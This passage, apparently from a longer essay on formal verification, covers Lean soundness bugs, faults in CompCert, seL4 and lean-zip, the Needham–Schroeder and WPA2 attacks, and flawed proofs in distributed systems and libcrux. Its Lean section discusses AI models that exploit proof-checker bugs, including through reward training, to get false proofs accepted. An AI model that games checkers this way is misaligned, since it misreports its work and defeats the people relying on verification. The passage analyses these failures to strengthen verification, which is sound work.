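A search discards every attempt that either checker rejects, so if there is a file that both would wrongly accept, a thorough enough search will tend to find it, even when the two bugs are unrelated. Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates therefore does not give the chance that both fail. The second checker still makes the search harder, because an attacker needs two bugs that one file can exploit. In the Collatz case, the official kernel and an up-to-date Nanoda did not have such a pair.

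It is unclear how much of the Collatz file came from searching and how much from design. Kumar told the Lean team that the timing was probably a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug. A comment on *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* says that Kumar had found the Lean bug and used it knowingly to publicise a company that uses a rival checker.

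Companies also train AI models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. A model makes an enormous number of attempts, and the training reinforces whatever passes, including a proof that exploits a bug in the checker. Training can therefore select false proofs even if nobody intends to deceive.

### Whether honest proofs were affected

The Lean team fixed the bug within an hour of Gopinathan's report and put out a corrected release the same day. In Lean's notes, the developers promise more testing and more independent checkers. They explained in a June talk that a public site already compares the results of several kernels, since a disagreement exposes a bug in at least one of them. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) describes the more ambitious approach of proving the checker itself correct. He has done this for parts of lean4lean and found another soundness bug in the process. The part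 that handles complicated data types, where the Collatz bug was, still has no such proof.

Defenders of Lean also argue, largely correctly, that the bugs did not affect honest work. Ordinary source code could not trigger the Collatz bug, because an earlier stage of Lean rejects the malformed definition. The three August faults also needed deliberately constructed input, according to Lean's September notes. Lean4lean is fast enough to recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and doing so would expose an accidental error unless lean4lean had the same fault.

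Some errors may occur without deliberate effort. Lean's developers found that older versions of an arithmetic library could produce wrong results in rare cases, and they had built some Linux releases with one of those versions until August. They do not say that triggering the error took deliberate effort. The bug in the proof-finding command could also have misled an honest user, although the kernel had not accepted any proof in that case.

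A bigger difficulty is deciding which proofs count as honest. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the checker, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For these it recommends Comparator, a tool that builds the proof in an isolated environment, exports it as plain data, rechecks it with the kernel and confirms that it proves the intended statement. The July bug behind the Collatz file also got past Comparator, because Comparator relied on the same kernel. Lean's notes for 10 August list a second bug that could get past it.

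Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more soundness bugs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes his comment that "This is going to keep happening." In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, declined to gloat because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Two specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on how serious the next case will be. Max expects that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator and take experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose. He reasons that training by reward regularly produces models that cheat, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their bugs on request or while trying to earn a reward. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks people will catch the cheating quickly. For example, writing the bad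 definition in the Collatz file as ordinary source code produces an error message, and the commands a cheat needs are unusual enough to find with a text search. His argument is strongest for short files, and he is more worried about an exploit hidden among millions of lines of AI-written code.

DeMillo and Lipton fear that one false result in a shared library could spread to everything built on it. That could happen, but Lean's users can recheck every old proof with a repaired kernel and see which ones fail. Nobody can do this for pen-and-paper proofs. After Reddi, Kale and Kumar found the bad step in the Adam proof, researchers had to work out for themselves which later papers had copied it.

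## Bugs found in verified compilers and kernels

A program with a correct proof and a sound checker can still have mistakes in the code around the proved part. People have searched for bugs in several programs with machine-checked proofs, including a compiler, an operating system kernel and a compression program.

### CompCert's theorem

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into processor instructions. A compiler bug can break a correct program, even one that has been proved correct. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy began more than twenty years ago, has a proof in Coq (now Rocq) that its translation preserves what the program does.

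Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, state CompCert's correctness theorem in words. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a C program, and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, then the assembly code runs correctly with the same observable behaviour as the C program, including what it prints. The theorem does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array.

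Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, write the conclusion as

Behav(s) ⊇ Behav(t)

where s is the source program, t is the compiled program, and Behav is the set of behaviours each could have. A C program can have several permitted behaviours because the standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. The compiled program may do only what the source program could have done.

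CompCert 2.4 compiled programs in 19 passes, each making one kind of change, such as replacing a variable whose value is known with a constant. For each pass, the proof pairs states of the original program with states of the changed one, and shows that they stay paired as the programs run. If the first pass gives Behav(s) ⊇ Behav(s₁) and the second gives Behav(s₁) ⊇ Behav(s₂), then Behav(s) ⊇ Behav(s₂). Repeating this step for the remaining passes gives Behav(s) ⊇ Behav(t).

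This chain covers only part of the path from the programmer's file to the processor. It starts after other code, most of it unproved, has read the file and worked out the types of the variables. It ends with a list of assembly instructions in memory. Unproved code then writes that list out as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into machine code.

### Random testing with Csmith

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually identified the faulty one. This works only if a program has a single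 correct output, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and ensure that 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour don't affect the result.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. In CompCert, the first such program was

`int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The expression `1 && x` is a signed integer, either 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the function should always return 1, but CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC returned 0. A compiler would get this result by treating the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, which reads the C file. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover C's conversions between integer types.

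Two other bugs led CompCert to produce an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's signed 16-bit field. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC omitted this limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program was produced.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which contains the proved optimisations. Csmith was designed to test this part of a compiler, and all the other compilers they tested had bugs there. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs in any part, after about six CPU-years of trying.

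This is good but limited evidence that the proof worked. At the time, Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so it could not have found bugs that depend on them. An ordinary compiler can also do well on such tests once its developers have fixed the bugs that the tests expose. LLVM 2.8 miscompiled only about two in a million random programs, though it came after several rounds of repairs that CompCert's middle did not need.

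Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no miscompilations. GCC, a standard C compiler, failed once in the first million and not at all in the second. A million runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about three in a million, since

(1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.05

so this test could not separate the two compilers. But Regehr had switched off GCC's optimisations, which CompCert's kept. He expected GCC to miscompile a few programs in a million with its optimiser on.

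In a comment on Regehr's post, Leroy wrote that Csmith had also found cases the developers had forgotten, where CompCert stopped with an internal error. These failures do not contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds and so would also hold for a compiler that rejected every program.

### Two bugs found by extending the proof

Programmers usually split a large program into files, compile each one separately and then link the results. CompCert 2.4 let them do this, but its theorem covered only programs that it compiled whole. Kang and colleagues extended the proof to separate compilation in less than two person-months, and found two bugs along the way. One of them affects this program, shown here without its routine lines:

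```
// a.c
int x;
extern int* const xptr;
int main() {
    x = 1;
    *xptr = 0;
    printf("%d\n", x + x);
}

// b.c
extern int x;
int* const xptr = &x;
```

The second file makes `xptr` point to `x`, so the line `*xptr = 0` sets `x` to 0 and the program should print 0. But CompCert compiled `a.c` without access to the second file. Because `a.c` gives the constant pointer `xptr` no value, CompCert treated it as having no value at all, and so as not pointing to `x`. It then treated `x` as still 1 and replaced `x + x` with 2, which the program printed.

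The faulty analysis had a correct proof, but the theorem covered only complete programs, in which a constant that has no value anywhere really is uninitialised. The conclusion failed when people used the compiler on separate parts of a program. Kang and colleagues discovered this when they tried and failed to prove that seeing only part of a program could make the analysis more cautious but never wrong.

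The other bug was a false axiom. Some processors need a helper function to convert a decimal number to a 64-bit integer, and CompCert's proof assumed, without any check, that the user's program did not define a function with the same name. A short program from Seoul National University defines its own helper that always returns 3, and CompCert 2.4 then converts 5.0 to 3. Kang and colleagues point out that the C standard reserves such names, so the program is at fault and CompCert is technically allowed to compile it in any way, but the axiom was still false.

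Leroy's team fixed both bugs in version 2.5. Version 2.7 uses the method of Kang and colleagues, so the theorem has covered separate compilation since June 2016.

### What CompCert's users still have to trust

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything outside CompCert's proof that could lead to wrong code. People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, on average, but Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that any of these had accidentally allowed a false theorem about CompCert to be proved. They also knew of no miscompilation caused by a bug in the program that converts CompCert from Coq's language into OCaml, the language in which it runs.

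Most of the listed bugs were in the last step, where CompCert expands its instructions and prints them as text. CompCert printed some rarely used multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. On four processor families, the code for copying a block of memory handled some combinations of registers wrongly, and CompCert produced incorrect programs without a warning. Two other bugs were in the front end. In one, a function contained a four-byte array with the same name as a three-byte array outside it, and CompCert used the wrong array's size.

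CompCert's specification also contained errors. Some of CompCert's instructions each stand for several machine instructions, which need spare registers for intermediate results. The specification lists the registers each one overwrites, but the lists were incomplete for three processor families. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert kept no values it needed later in the unlisted registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that relies on one of those registers keeping its value and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have produced wrong code.

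None of the bugs in the survey was in the proved parts. Monniaux and Boulmé add that nobody had found a bug caused by an axiom about outside code, but they overlook the false axiom in version 2.4. They are still convincing in their main observation that researchers give a lot of attention to removing axioms and the conversion to OCaml from the trusted base, while most bugs come from long, tedious lists of cases that nobody has tested systematically.

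### seL4 from specification to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C. The full chain of proofs has three links:

- The specification describes what the kernel does in response to each request. Researchers proved that a kernel meeting it can stop one program from changing or reading another's data without permission, apart from leaks through timing.
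- The C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. This link is called functional correctness.
- The machine code does what the C code does.

The seL4 team compiles the kernel with GCC, which has not been proved correct, and then uses automatic tools to try to prove that the output matches the C code. CompCert instead relies on a single proof that covers every program it compiles. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser as saying that the team doesn't use CompCert because nobody can be certain that it interprets C the same way the seL4 proofs do.

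Not every version of seL4 has all three links. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the proof for 64-bit Intel processors covers the C code but not the compiled binary, and the proofs cover only kernels that run on a single core.

The proofs also rest on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel all work correctly. In *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the project's forum, a developer explains that the proof tool will not finish if it encounters a C function with neither a proof nor an explicit assumption. This makes it hard for the team to overlook a piece of code, but the tool cannot check whether an assumption is true.

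seL4 reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. People have found small defects in every class of unproved code in the same configurations, such as the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. That code is much smaller than the 10,000 proved lines, which makes the contrast more striking. It is also closer to the hardware and probably harder to get right, so the proof may not account for the whole difference. The record is the project's own, and it depends on what the developers count as a defect in verified code.

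### The crash that the seL4 proof assumed away

On 22 July 2026 the developers released version 16.0.0 and disclosed a fault that let a program crash the whole system. The fault was present in all earlier versions for 32-bit Arm processors, except those that use the processor's support for virtual machines, so it affected kernels with a full set of proofs.

The fault involves the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Programs sometimes ask the kernel to write these copies back to main memory or discard them, which is called cache maintenance. From the description by seL4 (2026), the crash happens as follows:

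1. A program asks the kernel to make a block of memory available at some address. The kernel records the link between the two in a page table.
2. The program has the page table removed. The address no longer leads anywhere, but the program still holds a permission for the block that dates from before the removal.
3. The program uses this permission to ask for cache maintenance on the block.
4. The kernel does not check whether the block is still available, and runs the cache instruction on the dead address. The processor raises an error in the middle of the kernel's own work, and the system stops.

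The developers rated the fault critical, even though a program needs fairly broad rights over memory to exploit it and two common toolkits for building systems on seL4 do not grant those rights directly.

The proofs assume that the cache operations work and do not affect the kernel's behaviour. According to the list of assumptions, this holds if the kernel uses the operations correctly, which it did not do in this case. *The Proof*, an older account by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

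The developers attribute the fault to an assumption, so their record of no defects in verified code still stands. This is logically fair, but the distinction makes little difference to a user whose machine has crashed. The crash occurred because the kernel lacked a check, which the proof did not require because it treated the cache instruction as harmless.

In July 2024, seL4 (2024) had already reported a similar crash during cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm processors, in configurations without a proof. The same release fixed a fault on some Arm machines where a program that bypassed the cache could still see old data in memory the kernel had cleared. The developers wrote that this fault broke functional correctness in a sense.

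Version 16.0.0 repaired two other serious faults. On Arm, the kernel did not keep one register separate when switching between certain privileged programs, so one program could overwrite the other's value. Verified configurations also had this fault, because the proofs assume that switching works. On Intel processors, in a configuration without a proof, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run any code with the kernel's full privileges.

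The developers found several of the faults in this release while working on new proofs, much as Kang and colleagues had found the bugs in CompCert. To extend a proof, people have to write down the exact assumptions each piece of code relies on, and sometimes they discover that one is false.

In March 2026, four months before the release, Heiser wrote that the verification ruled out kernel crashes. He had mentioned the proof's assumptions just before, but a reader who remembered only the conclusion would have wrongly believed that the 32-bit Arm kernels could not crash.

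### lean-zip

lean-zip is a program for compressing and unpacking files. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes), at any compression level:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

In April 2026, kirancodes.me reported an attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing, a Claude model, wouldn't give up early because it knew the code had proofs. The agent then set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of mutated files and check for crashes. They made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in the Lean runtime and a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files.

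Both faults start with a 156-byte file whose header gives a false size for its contents. The parser, about which nothing had been proved, tries to allocate as much memory as the header specifies without checking that number against the file's actual size. If the header gives a size of a few exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program runs out of memory and stops.

If the header claims the largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime makes a worse mistake. It adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum is too large for a 64-bit number:

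24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the machine stores as 23

The runtime then sets aside about 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them. This is the same kind of error as the one in binary search, where a sum is correct for mathematical integers but wrong in machine arithmetic. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and so every program that relied on the runtime to allocate such arrays.

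The result is weaker evidence about the proof than 105 million runs might suggest. The theorem is about output, but the fuzzers checked only for crashes and memory errors. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs that have no theorems proved about them. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, and most of the fuzzers used files from elsewhere. On its own, the theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged instead of compressing it. Csmith's test of CompCert is better evidence because it compared what the compiled programs printed, which CompCert's theorem covers.

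### Where the faults were

The table groups the main faults by where they occurred. The trusted base includes CompCert's front end and the code that prints instructions, since anyone who runs a compiled program relies on both. "Unproved code or use" refers to features and uses of a system that the theorem does not cover.

| Location | CompCert | seL4 | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved part | No wrong-code bugs found | No functional correctness defects since 2009, by the project's own count | No memory errors found |
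| Trusted base | Six wrong-code bugs in the front end; faulty printing and expansion of instructions; a false axiom | Crash during cache maintenance; a register not kept separate | Overflow in the Lean runtime |
| Unproved code or use | Wrong result when linking separately compiled files | Escape from a virtual machine on Intel processors | Crash in the archive parser |
| Specification | Missing limit on a PowerPC field; incomplete lists of overwritten registers | None among these cases | None among these cases |

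None of these faults came from a proof-checker bug like the ones people found in Lean. The specification row might differ for other kinds of software, since faulty specifications have caused more trouble in cryptographic code.

The delivery robot would have nothing in the first row. The proofs for CompCert, seL4 and lean-zip are about the code that runs, while a convergence theorem in reinforcement learning is usually about an algorithm on paper. Unless somebody has proved that the training program implements that algorithm, all of the robot's software is unproved, including the libraries that do the arithmetic. So the good record of proved code gives the operator no direct reason to trust the robot's software.

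The table shows where faults were found in a few selected systems and cannot give failure rates. The systems were tested very unequally. CompCert had six CPU-years of tests aimed at its proved part, while lean-zip had one weekend of tests aimed mostly at crashes. seL4's fault count comes from its own developers, and nobody knows how many people have looked for faults in each part of the kernel. People who know that a system has a proof may also search mostly in the parts the proof doesn't cover, which would make those parts look worse by comparison.

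## Protocols and cryptographic code proved against the wrong statement

Even if a proof is valid and the code matches it exactly, the system can fail because the theorem covers something slightly different from what people needed. Some of the clearest cases involve security protocols, where attackers look for whatever the specification left out. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that computers use, for example, to establish who they are talking to.

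### Needham–Schroeder and the dishonest user

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a secret key, which only they can use to decrypt those messages. Each also makes up a nonce, a random number for a single use. If Alice and Bob already know each other's public keys, the protocol has three messages:

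1. Alice sends Bob her nonce N_A and her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob replies with N_A and his own nonce N_B, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends back N_B, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob when she gets N_A back. Bob likewise concludes that he is talking to Alice when he gets N_B back, because only Alice can read the second message.

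Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that Bob can be wrong. The attacker, here called Ivan, can intercept and send messages but cannot break the encryption. Ivan is also an ordinary user of the network, and Alice has her own reasons to contact him:

1. Alice sends Ivan N_A and her name, encrypted with Ivan's key.
2. Ivan decrypts this, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob.
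3. Bob thinks that Alice is contacting him and replies with N_A and N_B, encrypted with Alice's key.
4. Ivan intercepts the reply. He cannot read it, but he passes it on to Alice as if it were his own.
5. Alice finds N_A in it, as she expected, and returns N_B, encrypted with Ivan's key.
6. Ivan decrypts N_B and sends it to Bob, encrypted with Bob's key.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. Needham and Schroeder had suggested that the two sides could include the nonces in later messages to prove who sent them, since nobody else should know the nonces. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can use both nonces to order a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

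Bob's reasoning is correct as long as every user is honest. Only Alice can decrypt N_B, but she may do so in a session with someone else. A proof that assumed attackers were outsiders would therefore be valid but would not rule out the attack.

The repair is to put Bob's name in the second message. When Ivan passes that message on, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Ivan's, and stops. Lowe at first only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe, but later tested it in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996). FDR is a program that compares a model of a system with a specification. It found the attack on the original protocol, and found no attack on the repaired one in a small network. Lowe also proved that if the small network is secure, a network of any size is.

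### WPA2 and the reinstalled key

WPA2 is the protocol that encrypts traffic on most Wi-Fi networks. A laptop and a router start with a shared secret, such as the network's password, and exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

1. The router sends a nonce.
2. The laptop makes its own nonce, combines both nonces with the shared secret to get a session key, and sends its nonce to the router, which computes the same key.
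3. The router confirms that it has the key.
4. The laptop installs the key, meaning that it gets ready to encrypt with it, and sends a confirmation. The router then installs the key too.

After that, the laptop numbers its messages 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each one it turns the key and the number into a string of bits k, and combines k with the message p by the operation XOR, written ⊕. Using the same number twice with one key produces the same k twice:

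c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The attacker can see the encrypted messages c₁ and c₂. Anyone who knows or guesses p₁ can then work out p₂ without the key.

Wi-Fi often loses messages, so a router that does not receive the fourth message sends the third one again. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) presents an attack by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens that exploits this. The attacker blocks the fourth message, the router repeats the third, and the laptop installs the same key again. Installing a key resets the numbering to 0, so the laptop repeats numbers it has already used.

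Researchers had published proof sketches for the handshake in 2005, and others had proved the encryption method secure, but as Vanhoef pointed out, nobody had proved the two secure in combination. The attack contradicts neither result. The session key stays secret throughout, and the encryption is secure as long as no nonce repeats under the same key. The handshake proofs did not model when a device installs the key, so installing it twice broke no proved property.

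Fixing the protocol took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the pair found ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built a much more detailed model in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* (2020). It includes repeated messages and a sleep mode that had made some of the attacks possible, though it looks irrelevant to security. The model also lets the attacker exploit a reused number, whereas such models usually treat encryption as perfect.

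Cremers and colleagues first modeled the handshake without the countermeasures and confirmed that the known attacks appeared. If the attacks had been impossible even in that model, a proof that the countermeasures prevent them would not have shown that the countermeasures work. The researchers then proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

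In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes, and a protocol keeps the copies consistent. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose code had machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

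| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let servers carry out one request twice |
| Code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | Chapar applied duplicate messages again |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool passed every program when the prover crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Networks sometimes deliver a request twice. If the request is to add 1 to a counter, the server has to ignore the second copy. IronFleet's code did so, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the proof still went through. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification omitted this requirement, that it was not part of the property they had set out to prove, and that an application could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment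 to the source code explaining this. The reply is reasonable, but the omission had not been obvious even to researchers studying the specification closely.

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the code around it sent updates between servers over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer value. In one test, a client could read a reply but find that the request it answered had reverted to its earlier value, which Chapar is supposed to prevent. Its developers said that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the model requires.

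The bug in IronFleet's tools was a packaging mistake, not a flaw in the prover's reasoning. The download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build tool read a first message that reported no errors and ignored a later one about the crash, so it reported success for any program, including one that asserted "false".

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users.

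The proportions need care too. Protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555, so 16 bugs with the same mix would include no protocol bug about 70% of the time. But most of the 555 were in parts that the prototypes mostly lack, such as management tools. Communication, recovery, logging and the protocols together had 58 bugs, including the 12 in protocols. If the 11 bugs in the prototypes' interface code had come from that mix, the chance that none would be a protocol bug is

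(46/58)¹¹ ≈ 0.08

This calculation is rough, but together with the eight-month search it is fairly good evidence that the proofs kept bugs out of the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues explain that proofs would do this because a bug can survive in proved code only if the specification or the checker also has a fault that hides that particular bug.

A proof about a protocol on paper does not give the same protection. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a machine-checked proof, and many programmers have written their own versions from its published description. Lim, writing for Antithesis, which sells a testing service, reports bugs in every version the company tested. In HashiCorp Raft, for example, two parts of the program could change a server's state at the same time, although the protocol assumes that a server finishes one operation before starting another. As a result, two servers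 could record different commands at the same position. Lim also notes that Raft's formal specification leaves out some things real systems need, such as replacing a server.

### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, and the messaging service Signal uses some of its code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's claim that the library offers "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. (Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, calls the company CE Labs.)

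Nine of the vulnerabilities were in code that had no proof. One was a mistake about byte order on some machines, which caused decryption failures in Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, which numbered encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages the counter went back to 0, so the program would reuse a number with the same key, as a laptop does in the attack on WPA2.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. One concerns ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a compressed number y to 3329y/2<sup>d</sup>, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor before it divides and drops the fraction:

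Standard: (3329y + 2<sup>d−1</sup>) / 2<sup>d</sup>

Specification in libcrux: (3329y + 1664) / 2<sup>d</sup>

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is correct for compression, which divides by 3329, and someone apparently copied it to the formula for expansion. With d = 4, the specification expands 0 to 1664/16 = 104 instead of 0, and 1 to 312 instead of 208.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* states that the two formulas disagree on every input, but this is true only for d up to 10. For d = 11, which ML-KEM also uses, they agree on about 69% of inputs, including 0, so a single spot check could have missed the error.

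The running code used the correct formula, so this mistake did not harm users. Any genuine attempt to prove that the code met the specification would therefore have failed and exposed the mistake. Nobody made that attempt, because the project's build settings made the checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them. Cryspen's documentation still marked them as complete. The same settings hid a false statement in another proof, that all numbers of up to 12 bits fit in one bit.

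Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had replied to the first findings before Symbolic Software published these later ones. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) explained that verified libraries still have bugs, mostly in the unverified code around the proofs, and that users also have to trust the prover, the compilers and the system libraries. He reported that over nine years the developers of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source, twice found errors in its specifications, while users more often found bugs in its roughly 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. He also said that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise.

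Bhargavan wrote that nobody had so far found bugs in libcrux's verified code, and invited people to look. Symbolic Software responded by pointing to the wrong formula, the false statement about 12-bit numbers and a second error in the ML-KEM specification, a missing step. The running code was right in each case, so Bhargavan's claim still holds in a narrow sense. But a module whose proof nobody has checked is not verified, and its correct behaviour is not evidence of what verification achieved. Symbolic Software sells audits and was in a public dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

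Errors in a formal model can also leave the running code open to attack. In a zero-knowledge protocol, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret that proves it. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) examines a program for such a protocol with machine-checked proofs, which Pereira had helped to write. The proof that nobody can convince others of a false statement was wrong, and an attacker could make honest users accept one. The formal definition of secrecy was also too weak, so the party being convinced could recover the secret. These errors were more serious than those in libcrux's ML-KEM specification, because the program had the flaws that its proofs were supposed to rule out.

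### Testing a specification

Finding errors in specifications is becoming a larger share of verification work because AI can now write most of the proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its Claude models proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI to prove properties of Signal's encryption code. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rely on about 26,000 lines describing the required properties and the processor, which people have to trust. *libshrincs* (2026), a verified implementation of a signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, comes with a tutorial that teaches reviewers to check the definitions and assumptions without learning the proof language.

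The simplest check is to run the specification on inputs with known answers. Cryspen tested its code on standard examples. If it had also run the specification on some of them, it would have found the error in the ML-KEM formula, at least for d up to 10. This check requires a specification that a computer can execute, and Bhargavan reports that Cryspen is experimenting with specifications written in Rust, an ordinary programming language.

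Fonseca and colleagues recommend a second kind of test, breaking the code on purpose to see whether the proof fails. They wrote a tool that disables random pieces of IronFleet's code and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably does not require whatever the missing piece did. For three functions, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled duplicate handling and still passed. A developer had to choose the functions, and the search could take a lot of computation without that help.

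The same idea works for the verification tools. Giving IronFleet's build tool a program that asserts "false" would have revealed that the tool accepted everything. A similar test would have exposed the second specification bug that Fonseca and colleagues found, in an example program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that whenever a post announcing a photo was present, the photo was too, but it checked the post twice, so the check could never fail.

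People can also test a specification by proving consequences of it and checking whether they are acceptable. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single request to add 1 could leave the counter at any value. A counter should not behave this way, so the proof exposed a missing requirement without any change to the code. They suggest that someone other than the specification's writer should devise such tests, since the writer is likely to overlook the same thing twice.

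For a protocol, the equivalent is to check that the model allows known attacks when the defences are missing, as Cremers and colleagues did for WPA2. This works only for attacks that are already known. A program such as FDR can discover new ones by searching the attacker's possible moves, but it would not have found Lowe's attack if its model had not allowed the attacker to be a user of the network.

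The delivery robot's specification is easy to test this way. A robot that stays out of the loading bay for 500 steps and then parks there permanently is unacceptable but meets the budget. An operator who notices this before training can replace the budget with a limit on time in the bay on each trip.

None of these tests helps with unproved code, which contained nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Users need to know which code the proofs cover so that they can test the rest. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* states that its proofs cover only the core of Signal's new code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) says in its opening summary that the Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

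A handwritten list of which code is verified can be wrong. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the libcrux repository required reverifying all the code, but Symbolic Software found that no script in the repository ever switched on the full set of proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in libcrux and Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but large differences in how the projects document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically. The build system already records which proofs it has checked and which it has skipped. If it had generated the published list, libcrux's users would have seen that nobody had checked the proofs for these parts of ML-KEM.

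## What convergence and optimality bounds in safe reinforcement learning promise

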